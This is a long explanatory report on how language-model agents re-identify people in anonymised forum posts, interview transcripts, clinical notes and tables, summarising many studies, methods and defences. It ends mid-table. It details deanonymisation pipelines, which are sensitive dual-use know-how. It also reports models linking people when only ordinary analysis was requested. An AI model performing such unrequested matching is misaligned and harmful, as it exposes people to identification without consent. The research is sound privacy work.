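Researchers can't score an attack on truly anonymous people because they don't know the right answers. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with people whose identities they knew and hid the connection.

In their first experiment, an agent searched the open web instead of a fixed pool. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links, usernames and anything else that directly identified the person, but kept employers, interests and colleagues' names. The agent received a summary of each user and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, which gives a precision of 90%.

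At $1 to $4 per attempt, a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6, including the failed attempts.

The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, identifying 13 of 25 who posted in academic forums and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice. Many of the career posts described ordinary software jobs and included no employer or project to search for, so they could have come from thousands of people. The researchers also tried the agent on published interview transcripts, but nobody could fully verify its answers.

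With an agent on the open web, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and *AgentDoxx* (2026), a later study of web-searching agents, notes that earlier work had shown such attacks to be feasible without systematically measuring what web search adds. The four-stage procedure avoids the problem because it uses a fixed pool. The researchers tested it on three tasks and compared it with versions of the Netflix attack:

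| Task | Targets | Candidates | Classical recall at 99% precision | Model recall at 90% precision | Model recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a person on LinkedIn | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Match the earlier and later halves of a Reddit history | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Match users of Reddit's main film forum to their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |

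In the LinkedIn task, the classical method reduced each person to a list drawn from 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. It compared two people by dividing the total weight of the attributes they shared by the total weight of the attributes either had. An attribute that c people had was weighted 1/log(1+c), so rarer attributes counted for more. The models worked from written summaries, which can include details missing from the list of attributes. The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% therefore reflects both better matching and richer information.

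Most of that gain came from reasoning. Embedding search alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, and having the model read the shortlist raised recall to 45.1%. At 90% precision the increase was smaller, from 26.3% to 54.2%. Longer reasoning in the final check mainly helped the model separate near-certain matches from likely ones. It raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision but brought no gain at 90%.

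For the second task, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into two periods at least a year apart, with 100 or more comments in each. They also replaced the confidence score with a tournament. A model compared proposed matches in pairs and chose the more plausible one in each, and 15 rounds of this produced a ranking of all the proposed matches. The tournament raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. It needs many targets, so it suits a recipient who holds a whole file but is useless to someone looking for one person.

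The film task was much harder because the only evidence was what people had written about films. Nearly half of the users had discussed just one film in both places. At 99% precision, the models matched 1.2% of these users, compared with 17.0% of those who had discussed ten or more. The film task is also the fairest of the three comparisons, since both methods began with the same films, ratings and dates. However, the models' final check also used the full reviews.

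### Larger pools and missing people

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. In the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Embedding search alone fell more steeply, from 47.6% to 26.6%. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Every tenfold increase in the candidate pool therefore lowers recall by about 9 percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% recall with a million candidates, but nobody has tested this. An attacker who receives shared data may not need to search a pool that large. If the file covers the staff of one company or the patients of one clinic, the attacker can ignore everyone else.

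In all three tasks, every target had a match in the pool. Outside an experiment, many people have no second account or public profile to find, so any name the attacker gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users without a match and calculated how the attack would perform as matches became rarer. They report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. That figure is uncertain, because the attack could make only about one false claim per million unmatched people to keep 90% precision when matches are that rare, and 5,000 unmatched users are too few to measure such a low error rate.

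Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, also included people without a match. They studied services that pass a customer's questions to an AI company without revealing who the customer is. The company may still hold older conversations under the customer's name, which it can compare with the anonymous questions. Using embeddings without a reasoning stage, the researchers correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers. In groups of 500 to 1,500 general chatbot users, they did so for at most about 10%.

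In those results, the attack could match up to 10% of unknown customers to somebody else's account, a far looser standard than 99% precision. The programmers also had more conversations each, an average of 27 compared with 7, and there were fewer of them to tell apart. The study therefore cannot show whether they were easier to recognise because they were programmers or because they were a smaller group with longer histories.

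### People who try to stay hidden

The recall figures are probably too high for people who care about anonymity. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn has little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a home town, so their comments may still reveal more than a cautious person's would, even after the name is deleted. Splitting one Reddit account has a different weakness, because the same person wrote both halves under a single identity. Someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness may take care not to mention the hobbies they discussed on the first. A reader of Lermen and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong raised the same objection, and the researchers accept in their paper that they may have overestimated recall.

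Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of false claims should hold in other settings even if recall does not. A guarded profile gives the model less information, so a well-calibrated attacker should abstain more often rather than make more wrong guesses. They conclude that when the attack produces a name, the name is likely to be correct in any setting.

An attacker's precision may be lower for people who guard their identity than for people who are careless about it. Suppose an attacker examines 1,000 careless people and names 450 correctly and 5 wrongly, for a precision of about 99%. Among 1,000 guarded people, the attacker might name only 20 correctly, and if the number of wrong names stays at 5, precision drops to 80%. Guarded people may also invent a city or a job to mislead readers, and those details could match a real person. A recipient who applied the published thresholds to whistleblowers'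 statements could therefore accuse the wrong person more often than the experiments suggest.

### Recognising a writer from a single text

In spring 2026 several journalists found that a model could sometimes name them without a search or a list of candidates. Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished drafts, including some from her school days. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150-word snippets were enough. The model also identified Semafor's Tom Chivers from part of his 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because it may have seen the book in training. Claude failed to identify people who had published nothing under their real names. The blogger justismills objected in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that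 the demonstrations involved famous people.

In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reported measurements in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, candidate list or writing samples. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

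Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments posted after its training data ended. Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%. An attacker would still have to link the username to a person, perhaps with the methods that Lermen and colleagues tested.

The model did better when it had probably seen more of the writer's work. Fable 5.2 recognised 2% of comments by users who had been inactive in that forum over the previous year, 13% of those by users with 1 to 50 posts and 69% of those by users with more than 500. The researchers also gave it only the name of each ICML reviewer and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. The blogger's objection therefore holds for people who have written little in public, but not for prolific users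 of a programming forum, most of whom are not famous.

The models' reported confidence also helped show which answers were likely to be wrong. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. An attacker could keep these answers and discard the rest, as in the calibration stage.

Subject matter explains part of the result. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information from 34 recent papers on language technology. With five keywords, it correctly guessed one of the authors for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract it reached 53%, and with the full text 76%. Paraphrasing removes some of the clues in a person's style but leaves the subject unchanged. When another model reworded the Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 17% to 10%.

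Recognition undermines the assumption that a recipient has no auxiliary information. The recipient of a set of unsigned reviews may have no other data about the reviewers, but a model trained on much of the internet contains some such data. The sharer cannot inspect that information or ask the recipient to delete it.

Lermen and colleagues considered whether their models had memorised Hacker News and Reddit during training. They took the gains from longer reasoning as evidence that memory alone could not explain the results. That evidence is harder to interpret because Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps models recall people they barely know. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit accounts it rated as only slightly familiar rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 38% at the highest. Some of the success on public forums may therefore depend on training data, and might not carry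 over to company emails or hospital files that no model was trained on.

### Lower cost or greater skill?

The argument that models mainly reduce the effort of investigation depends partly on how much time they save. According to the conference summary of Lermen and colleagues' work, a model takes minutes per target, while a human investigator takes hours. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) similarly describes expertise, custom engineering and manual labour as the practical obstacles to older attacks. The time comparison is an estimate, however, because Lermen and colleagues did not have investigators try to identify the same 338 people.

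The argument is convincing for clues that someone can look up. A patient reader with a search engine could understand everything in Edith Frost's posts. Models still have the advantage of broader knowledge. In the 2023 Reddit study, GPT-4 did better on clues that human labellers had needed to look up online than on clues that mainly required reasoning. A reader from Oslo would have to suspect that "hook turn", a term familiar to people in Melbourne, was worth searching for before they could look it up.

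There is also some evidence of greater skill. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the titles and abstracts of new papers, along with five possible expert authors for each. The models narrowed down the likely authors more efficiently than humans did. This is modest support, because picking from five names is much easier than finding one person among thousands.

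The ICML result is harder to explain by cost. The 15,136 reviews came from 3,342 people, and no investigator has read enough of their work to recognise each of them from a single review. A senior researcher might recognise a few close colleagues, but paying for more of that researcher's time would not make it possible to recognise thousands of strangers.

How a sharer should check a text depends on whether a model follows clues or recognises the author. A careful reader can find clues by looking for anything a determined investigator might use. But the same reader may find nothing risky in a review that contains no name, workplace or personal story, even though a model may still be able to recognise its author.

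## Can people be identified in redacted interviews and clinical notes?

Outsiders usually see interviews and clinical notes only after names and other identifying details have been deleted. In tests on interviews redacted this way, search agents still identified some speakers, mostly people whose work is easy to find online. In tests on clinical notes, the share identified ranged from almost none to about one in eleven, largely because the researchers gave their attackers different starting information.

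### The Anthropic interviews

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Its model Claude had interviewed 1,000 members of the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic said the participants had consented to the release, and it redacted some details before publishing.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tried to identify the scientists. Claude had opened these interviews by asking about a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. Such answers are unusually easy to trace because a published paper describes the same methods and results under its authors' names.

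In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), a model first picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. A search agent then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li accepted six after reading the transcripts and the papers. The seventh interviewee's project was probably still under review, but the agent had found earlier papers by much the same group of authors. That interviewee may become identifiable once the project is published.

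Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Finding the publication identifies the speaker if it has a single author, as a thesis does, but a joint paper only narrows the search to its co-authors.

The transcripts contain statements the speakers might not want linked to their names. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid.

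Li told Anthropic about the attack within a day of the release and suggested taking the dataset down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

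If Anthropic relied on consent, it did not need the transcripts to be anonymous. But the script for the workforce interviews included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Someone who read that could agree to publication without expecting a search agent to find their name.

### Why the success rates differ

Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that Li identified "a subset" of the interviews. The size of that subset depends on which interviews one counts. Two later attacks on the same dataset produced different rates again:

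| Attack | Transcripts attacked | Matches | Share of those attacked | Share of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 interviewees | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of all interviewees |

The first two attacks started with the people who were easiest to find. Their rates of about a quarter apply to scientists who discuss identifiable research, and are weak evidence of the risk to an office worker who describes using AI to draft emails. The third rate covers all the interviewees, 80% of whom came from the general workforce. Scientists had the highest match rate in that attack too, and only three of the 43 matches were people in creative jobs.

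The three attacks also counted different things as a match. Li counted a transcript as matched when the publication was clearly the right one. Lermen and colleagues counted named people. Their agent named 11 scientists and, in the other 22 cases, refused or gave no name. The researchers judged the matches by hand and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the matches.

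In the third attack, described in *AgentDoxx*, Li and Jianing Wen's first pass gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but in 60 of these the agent had only found Anthropic's dataset online. They ran the promising cases up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This removes lucky guesses, but a mistake that the model repeats would still pass, so the 43 matches may include some wrong people. The matches may also leave out many people whom a stronger model would find, because the researchers mostly used a small one, GPT-5.4-mini.

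Some models declined to identify people, but all three attacks found matches anyway, so a sharer cannot rely on refusals for protection.

### Interviews with known subjects

To measure success properly, Wen and Li needed interviews with people whose names they knew. In October 2026 they reported tests on 822 invented interviews, each about a different real person. These people had all answered questions on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and invite questions, and had linked to a web page about themselves. A model collected facts about each person from these pages. GPT-5.4-mini then used the facts to write an interview about how that person used AI at work, with eight questions modelled on Anthropic's.

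The researchers told the model to describe employers and publications without naming them. Two other models checked the interviews for identifying details and factual errors. People then reviewed every problem the models flagged and removed all personal names.

Thirty volunteers who read a mixture of real and invented interviews could not tell them apart, answering correctly 49.3% of the time. But the invented interviews probably contain more identifying clues than real ones, because the researchers told the model to include as many of the collected facts as it naturally could. About 52% of those facts appeared in some form.

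The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Those with web access could run up to ten searches per interview, with results from r/IAmA removed. The five best configurations identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

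Finding the right page was harder than recognising it. Even the best configuration retrieved a page with the subject's name for only 53.3% of the interviews. When the name appeared in the results, the models gave the right answer 91.2% of the time. People with little about them online are therefore harder to identify, but so are some famous people. When the researchers counted only confident answers, average recall was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. They suggest this is because a professor's employer, field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

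Without searching the web, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash also named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash had web access, they often used it to confirm a guess. In nearly half of their correct answers, they searched for the person's name before reading any result that contained it. A recipient that analyses transcripts offline could therefore still identify some well-known speakers.

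The models' confidence labels made the attack more reliable. A model could suggest several names for one interview, and only 18% to 45% of all names suggested by the six strongest configurations with web access were correct. Among names that the model labelled "high" or "very high" confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. However, the labels mean different things in different models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the "very high" names were correct, but only 44% of the "high" ones were.

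Everyone in the test behind the 48% figure had chosen to speak publicly under their own name, and 30% were journalists or filmmakers, so the figure does not estimate the risk to ordinary employees. The 3.4% figure from Anthropic's real interviews is a better guide to a mixed group of workers, though it comes from a weaker model and there are no known correct answers to check it against.

### What protected the interviewees

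Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already identified, so the success rates start much higher than in the full set. The table gives the average for 12 configurations and the result for Kimi K3, one of the strongest attackers:

| Defence | Characters changed | Average identified | Kimi K3 identified |
|---|---|---|---|
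| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Paraphrase the identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Delete the identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Tell the model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% | 7.0% |

The researchers tried masking, the usual way to redact text, with Presidio, a popular tool that looks for names and other standard identifiers. It found little to remove because the interviews already described employers and publications without naming them. But a job, a project and the years someone spent on it may together identify that person.

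The researchers trained a small model to find such passages, using records of successful attacks that included what the attackers had searched for. Deleting the passages it marked worked much better than masking. But those passages may also be the ones that make an interview worth reading.

False details had a similar effect while changing less text. They stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. In other interviews, some models treated a detail that contradicted the rest as a transcription error and still named the right person. False details also make the data less accurate and may lead an attacker to accuse the wrong person.

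The last row is the least useful to a sharer because the instruction was in the attacker's prompt, and a recipient who wants to identify people would leave it out. The instruction might still keep an honest recipient's agent from identifying someone by accident, but two of the weaker models, GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting and Llama 4 Maverick, mostly ignored it.

Models that followed the instruction often found the person anyway. In 989 of 1,716 runs the model gave no name, but in 37% of those runs the name had appeared in its search results. In 58% of them the answer still described the person, for example by job, employer and field of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody in its answers, although its searches had found the right name for 62% of the interviews. A recipient that stores its agents' search records could therefore hold the names even if no report mentions them.

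### Finding the identifiers in clinical notes

Hospitals usually redact clinical notes with software that searches for names, dates, addresses and record numbers. The software may miss an identifier, and the remaining text, much of it medical, may also identify the patient.

Local identifiers are easy to overlook. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested redaction tools on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. PHI, or protected health information, is the American legal term for identifiable health data. Three trained annotators had created the answer key by marking 5,322 identifiers in the notes.

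Stanford's TiDE, a specialised tool, found 75.9% of the marked identifiers, and a second specialised tool found 80.1%. TiDE normally also uses a list of each patient's known details, but the researchers withheld it so that every system had the same input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0%. It missed some identifiers that a local reader would recognise, including the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH", and names of buildings. When the researchers added such categories to the instructions, the model missed 13 identifiers of this kind, down from 61.

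The annotators had missed local identifiers too. The language models redacted 414 items that were not in the answer key, and these were initially counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them, in the ten notes where the models and the key disagreed most, and judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers. After the researchers corrected the key for those notes, the share of identifiers that Claude found with its original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. The key may have fewer omissions in the other 90 notes. Still, software will score too high if the annotators missed the same identifiers it did.

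A missed identifier does not necessarily reveal who a patient is. A university that receives notes from Texas Children's Hospital learns nothing new if "TCH" is left in them. A particular clinic, a rare cancer and a date might together identify a patient, but Palacios and colleagues did not try to identify anyone.

Hospitals can use language models to remove identifiers from notes without sending the notes to an outside company. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined a model running on a single graphics card with older methods. The combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers in nursing notes. In discharge summaries it found 95.3%, and nearly all the misses were names that Burkin's software had invented to fill blanks of unknown type. When Burkin had the model check its own findings, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers,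 so a second check by the same model can undo much of the protection.

These results come from particular sets of notes, so a hospital cannot assume its own notes will produce the same scores. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues warn in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* that papers on redaction with language models often report near-perfect results but have problems with reproducibility and usefulness.

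### The Erlangen result

The most reassuring study is *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026), which ran 13 detectors, including language models, on the same text and replaced everything that any of them flagged. In 400 German discharge letters, only one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained. In a newsletter post of the same title, Maier (2026) concluded that with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

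Because it flagged so much, the software also altered about 13% of the ordinary words in the letters and 38% in a collection of company emails. The effect on research depends on the task. With all 15 tested detectors, a model's score for extracting medications fell by about 0.02, from an already low 0.371. In a collection of news and other texts, the 13 detectors caught 99% of personal names in English, but only 93% in Chinese and 88% in Arabic.

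The researchers then attacked the protected text in three ways.

The software replaced each name with an invented one and used the same replacement throughout. If "Weber" became "Klein" and "Klein" appeared often, an attacker might guess that it stood for a common real name. The attack used a public list of name frequencies and identified nobody.

People who appear in many documents may be recognisable from the words near their names. In the company emails, an attack using those words ranked the right person first in 72% of attempts on the original text, but in 0.9% after the replacement. A version trained on labelled examples reached 3.9%. Random guessing would have succeeded about once in 3,700 attempts. On the discharge letters, neither version did better than chance.

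A language model had to choose the right name from ten candidates. In published court judgments, it succeeded 11% of the time when the text contained invented names, which is close to guessing, and 34% of the time when the text had a neutral label such as "PERSON" instead. The researchers think the model remembered the judgments from training and that the invented names misled it. But an attacker who knows the method can replace the invented names with labels. On the hospital letters, which are not freely available online, the model did no better than chance with either invented names or labels.

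Maier and colleagues conclude that the main danger is names the detectors miss. When they replaced a name only if two detectors agreed, the number of personal names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack based on surrounding words succeeded five times as often.

The low results on the discharge letters are weaker evidence than they seem. The letters came from an already de-identified dataset, and the researchers had inserted the names themselves. More than half of the people appeared in only one letter, and most letters used similar medical language, so the surrounding-words attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time even before the researchers replaced any names. They also left dates in the text and did not count them as missed identifiers. When they tried to recover names, they did not search the web for a patient's job or hobby, or compare the letters with a hospital's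 records.

### Attackers with a list of patients

Two other studies gave the attacker a list of patients, and both found that redacted notes could sometimes lead to the right one.

*DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) tested whether redacted notes about heart-failure patients in New York could be matched to rows of a patient table. One small model was trained to produce embeddings of the notes and another to produce embeddings of the rows, and the attack chose the row most similar to each note. After the best redaction tool had masked more than 20% of the text, the attack still matched over 9% of the notes to the right patient among several thousand.

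This was possible because the table's columns could include birth date, address, postcode and medical record number, so any fragment left in a note might match. The researchers looked at correct matches in heavily masked notes and attributed about half of them to quasi-identifiers. In one case, age, sex and city of origin were enough to identify the patient because no other patient in the table shared all three.

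The researchers also made the task easier by choosing notes that repeated many details from the table. And the attacker needed tens of thousands of other notes, redacted with the same tool, to train the models. A hospital employee might have all this, but a university that received only the redacted notes would not.

In the second study, *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise Safe Harbor, the American list of 18 identifiers to remove. They argue that deleting these identifiers leaves too much identifying information behind, because a patient's identity also influences their illnesses and everything else in the note. They give the example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage. Even without her birth date and postcode, a reader can infer that she is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. Removing such information would also remove much of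 what makes the note medically useful, which is the paradox in the title.

To test the argument, the researchers took 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and redacted them with a standard tool. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. The attack then found everyone in the patient database who fitted the predictions and picked one at random. Its chance of success was

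chance of identification = chance that the right patient is in the group × 1 / size of the group

If the group had 60 people and included the right patient 20% of the time, an attacker who picked one person at random would have a 0.2 × 1/60 chance of identifying the patient, or about 0.33%. The best reported result was 0.34%, or about one patient in 290. An attacker who always guessed the most common values would have identified at most 0.0091% of patients, or one in 11,000.

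The attack was 37 times better than simple guessing, but it failed more than 99% of the time, even with a complete patient list and labelled notes for training. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% success rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. That estimate depends on attackers having a separate patient list for every hospital. With one national list, many more people would fit each set of predictions, so picking one of them at random would rarely identify the right person.

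A real attacker could also do better than 0.34%. The attacker in the study chose at random from the group and ignored unusual details that might have identified the person. The researchers suggest that a search agent could use such details, but they did not test one.

Another of their experiments measured how well the model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 82.8 with the full note, 78.4 with the redacted note and 58.6 with the diagnosis alone. Redaction therefore removed little of the information about where patients lived. But knowing a patient's borough does not identify them, because a New York borough has hundreds of thousands of residents or more. The diagnosis alone revealed little even about the borough, since 58.6 is only slightly better than guessing.

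### What each attacker was assumed to hold

The reassuring and the alarming results can both be right, because the researchers tested different attackers:

| Study | What the attacker had | Result after redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | A public list of name frequencies, or other documents about the same people | Nobody from name frequencies; 0.9% to 3.9% of attempts on emails; no better than chance on hospital letters |
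| Morris and colleagues | The hospital's detailed patient table and many training notes | Over 9% of notes matched |
| Jiang and colleagues | A patient database with six broad facts, and labelled training notes | At most 0.34% of patients identified |
| *AgentDoxx* | Web search and whatever the model had learned in training | Up to 85.3% of interviews chosen because a model had already identified them |

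The *AgentDoxx* percentage is not comparable with the others because the people in that study were public figures or had at least publicised themselves. None of the three clinical studies gave an attacker access to the web, so they do not show how often a search agent could identify ordinary patients from their notes.

How useful a detail in the invented hospital's notes is to an attacker depends on what other information the attacker has. "Judges at national orchid shows" contains no name, so the Erlangen detectors could leave it in place and still get a perfect score. A patient table with no column for hobbies would not help an attacker use it either, but a search agent could look up the judges and find Edith Frost. A web search is unlikely to reveal which patient is "Allergic to penicillin", but an insurer with its own medical records could use the allergy to narrow down the candidates.

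## What does AI add to the re-identification of rows in a table?

Language models add little to matching two tidy tables, because ordinary software already does it well. They help more with the work around the matching, such as finding a second source, making its columns comparable and writing the code. They also sometimes match people when nobody asked them to, which is a problem for agreements that forbid only deliberate attempts.

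### A unique row still needs a name

A row's uniqueness is a property of the data, but whether someone can find the person it describes depends on their tools and what other information they can get. Row P3 in the hospital's k=5 table, for example, is unique, but it leads to Edith Frost only if another source connects her name with the same details.

Rows become unique quickly, because each added column multiplies the number of possible combinations. Suppose that a region has a million people, spread evenly over every combination:

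| Columns | Possible combinations | People per combination | Chance that a person is unique | Chance that a match is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and 80 birth years | 160 | 6,250 | Almost 0% | 0.02% |
| Plus 100 postcodes | 16,000 | 62.5 | Almost 0% | 1.6% |
| Plus 50 occupations | 800,000 | 1.25 | 29% | 57% |
| Plus number of children (0 to 5) | 4,800,000 | 0.21 | 81% | 90% |

The last two columns use formulas from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. If n is the population and p is the probability that any one person has a given combination, then

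chance of being unique = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

chance of a correct match = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (n × p)

The first formula gives the chance that none of the other n−1 people shares the combination. The second also counts correct guesses, since an attacker who finds two people with the same details has a 1 in 2 chance of choosing the right one.

Some combinations of traits are much rarer than others. Few 25-year-olds have five children, and few 80-year-olds have a job. The researchers' model therefore estimates how common each value is and how strongly each pair of columns is related. Using a sample of 1% of a population, it estimated the share of people whose combination of values is unique, with an average error of about 4 percentage points.

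The researchers applied the model to Governor Weld. His combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex had a 58% chance of being unique, so Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the health records had also shown that he had five children, the match would have had a 99.8% chance of being correct.

The study is best known for its estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. In the abstract, the researchers make the stronger claim that 99.98% of Americans "would be correctly re-identified" in any dataset with 15 such attributes. That is true only if the attacker already knows all 15 facts about the target, and the researchers did not try to find those facts about anyone.

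The model is more useful against a common defence of data sharing. An insurer that releases records on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers can argue that a matching row might describe one of the other 99,000. The model estimates the probability of this, which is often low. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, add that an attacker who finds a row using three facts can check it against other facts they know about the person. If two more facts also fit, the match is probably right.

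### From a small test to a large population

A method that identifies people in a group of 100 may fail in a city. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give a formula for forecasting how accuracy falls as the group grows. One of its two parameters measures how much identifying information the attacker has on average, and the other measures how much of the population has rare combinations of details. In their example, a method that is right for 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would be right for about 21% in a group of 10,000.

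When the researchers forecast results for groups ten times larger than those tested, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods. Simpler curves often had much larger errors. Those errors are a reason to distrust the straight line that Lermen and colleagues fitted to their results, at least beyond the 89,000 candidates they tested.

A low forecast does not make a file safe. If a method identifies 5% of people, those people are still identifiable, and a better-informed attacker may identify more. The forecast is also based on a test in which the attacker already has usable information about each target, and somebody has to find that information first.

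### The Netflix and AOL records again

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could repeat the two famous re-identifications of the 2000s without custom-built software.

For Netflix, they drew three samples of 1,000 subscribers. They gave each agent between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings and asked which of the 1,000 records belonged to that person. To imitate an attacker's imperfect knowledge, they changed half of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. The agents could write and run code but could not search the web. Their instructions, in plain English, were to compare films, ratings, dates and overall patterns. The researchers ran the 2008 algorithm on the same data with two settings for how far dates could differ:

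| Ratings known | 2008 algorithm | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With six or eight ratings, GPT-5 had almost no advantage over an 18-year-old algorithm. With two ratings, it did much better than the algorithm because it used weak hints such as slightly closer dates. Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved, and its results with two ratings varied widely between samples.

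GPT-5's lead may come partly from guessing more often. The 2008 algorithm gives no answer in close cases, and the success rate counts no answer the same as a wrong one. The test was also easier than the original problem, since the real Netflix file was about 480 times larger than each sample. But the agents clearly removed the need for expertise, since an attacker no longer has to understand the algorithm or even know that it exists.

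The AOL test was closer to an investigation. The researchers removed search histories in which users had identified themselves, for instance by searching for their own names, and then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini read each history and searched the web for a person who fitted. It named 10 people whom the researchers could match to public evidence. Because the researchers had picked promising histories, the result does not mean that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable. None of the 10 confirmed the match, unlike Thelma Arnold, whom journalists identified from her AOL searches in 2006. But the agent did the same kind of work as those journalists, and did it for 10 people rather than one.

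The team also tried two collections of conversations with AI. The agent identified six people from Anthropic's interviews with scientists, the same number as Li did. It identified one person, a member of the researchers' own group, from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. Most of the other chats contained too few clues.

### Identities nobody asked for

The most important result for data-sharing agreements comes from a third test, which Ko and colleagues call InferLink. They invented pairs of ten-row tables, one anonymous and one with identified people, with exactly one person appearing in both. The tables shared five columns, two of which held rare values that could identify that person.

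The researchers used 60 such pairs and made three requests about each. In one example, the first request was to find out whether customers who write product reviews spend more money. The second was to find any customer who appeared in both tables. The third was to find the anonymous reviews of one particular customer. The table shows how often the model matched the right person:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
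|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
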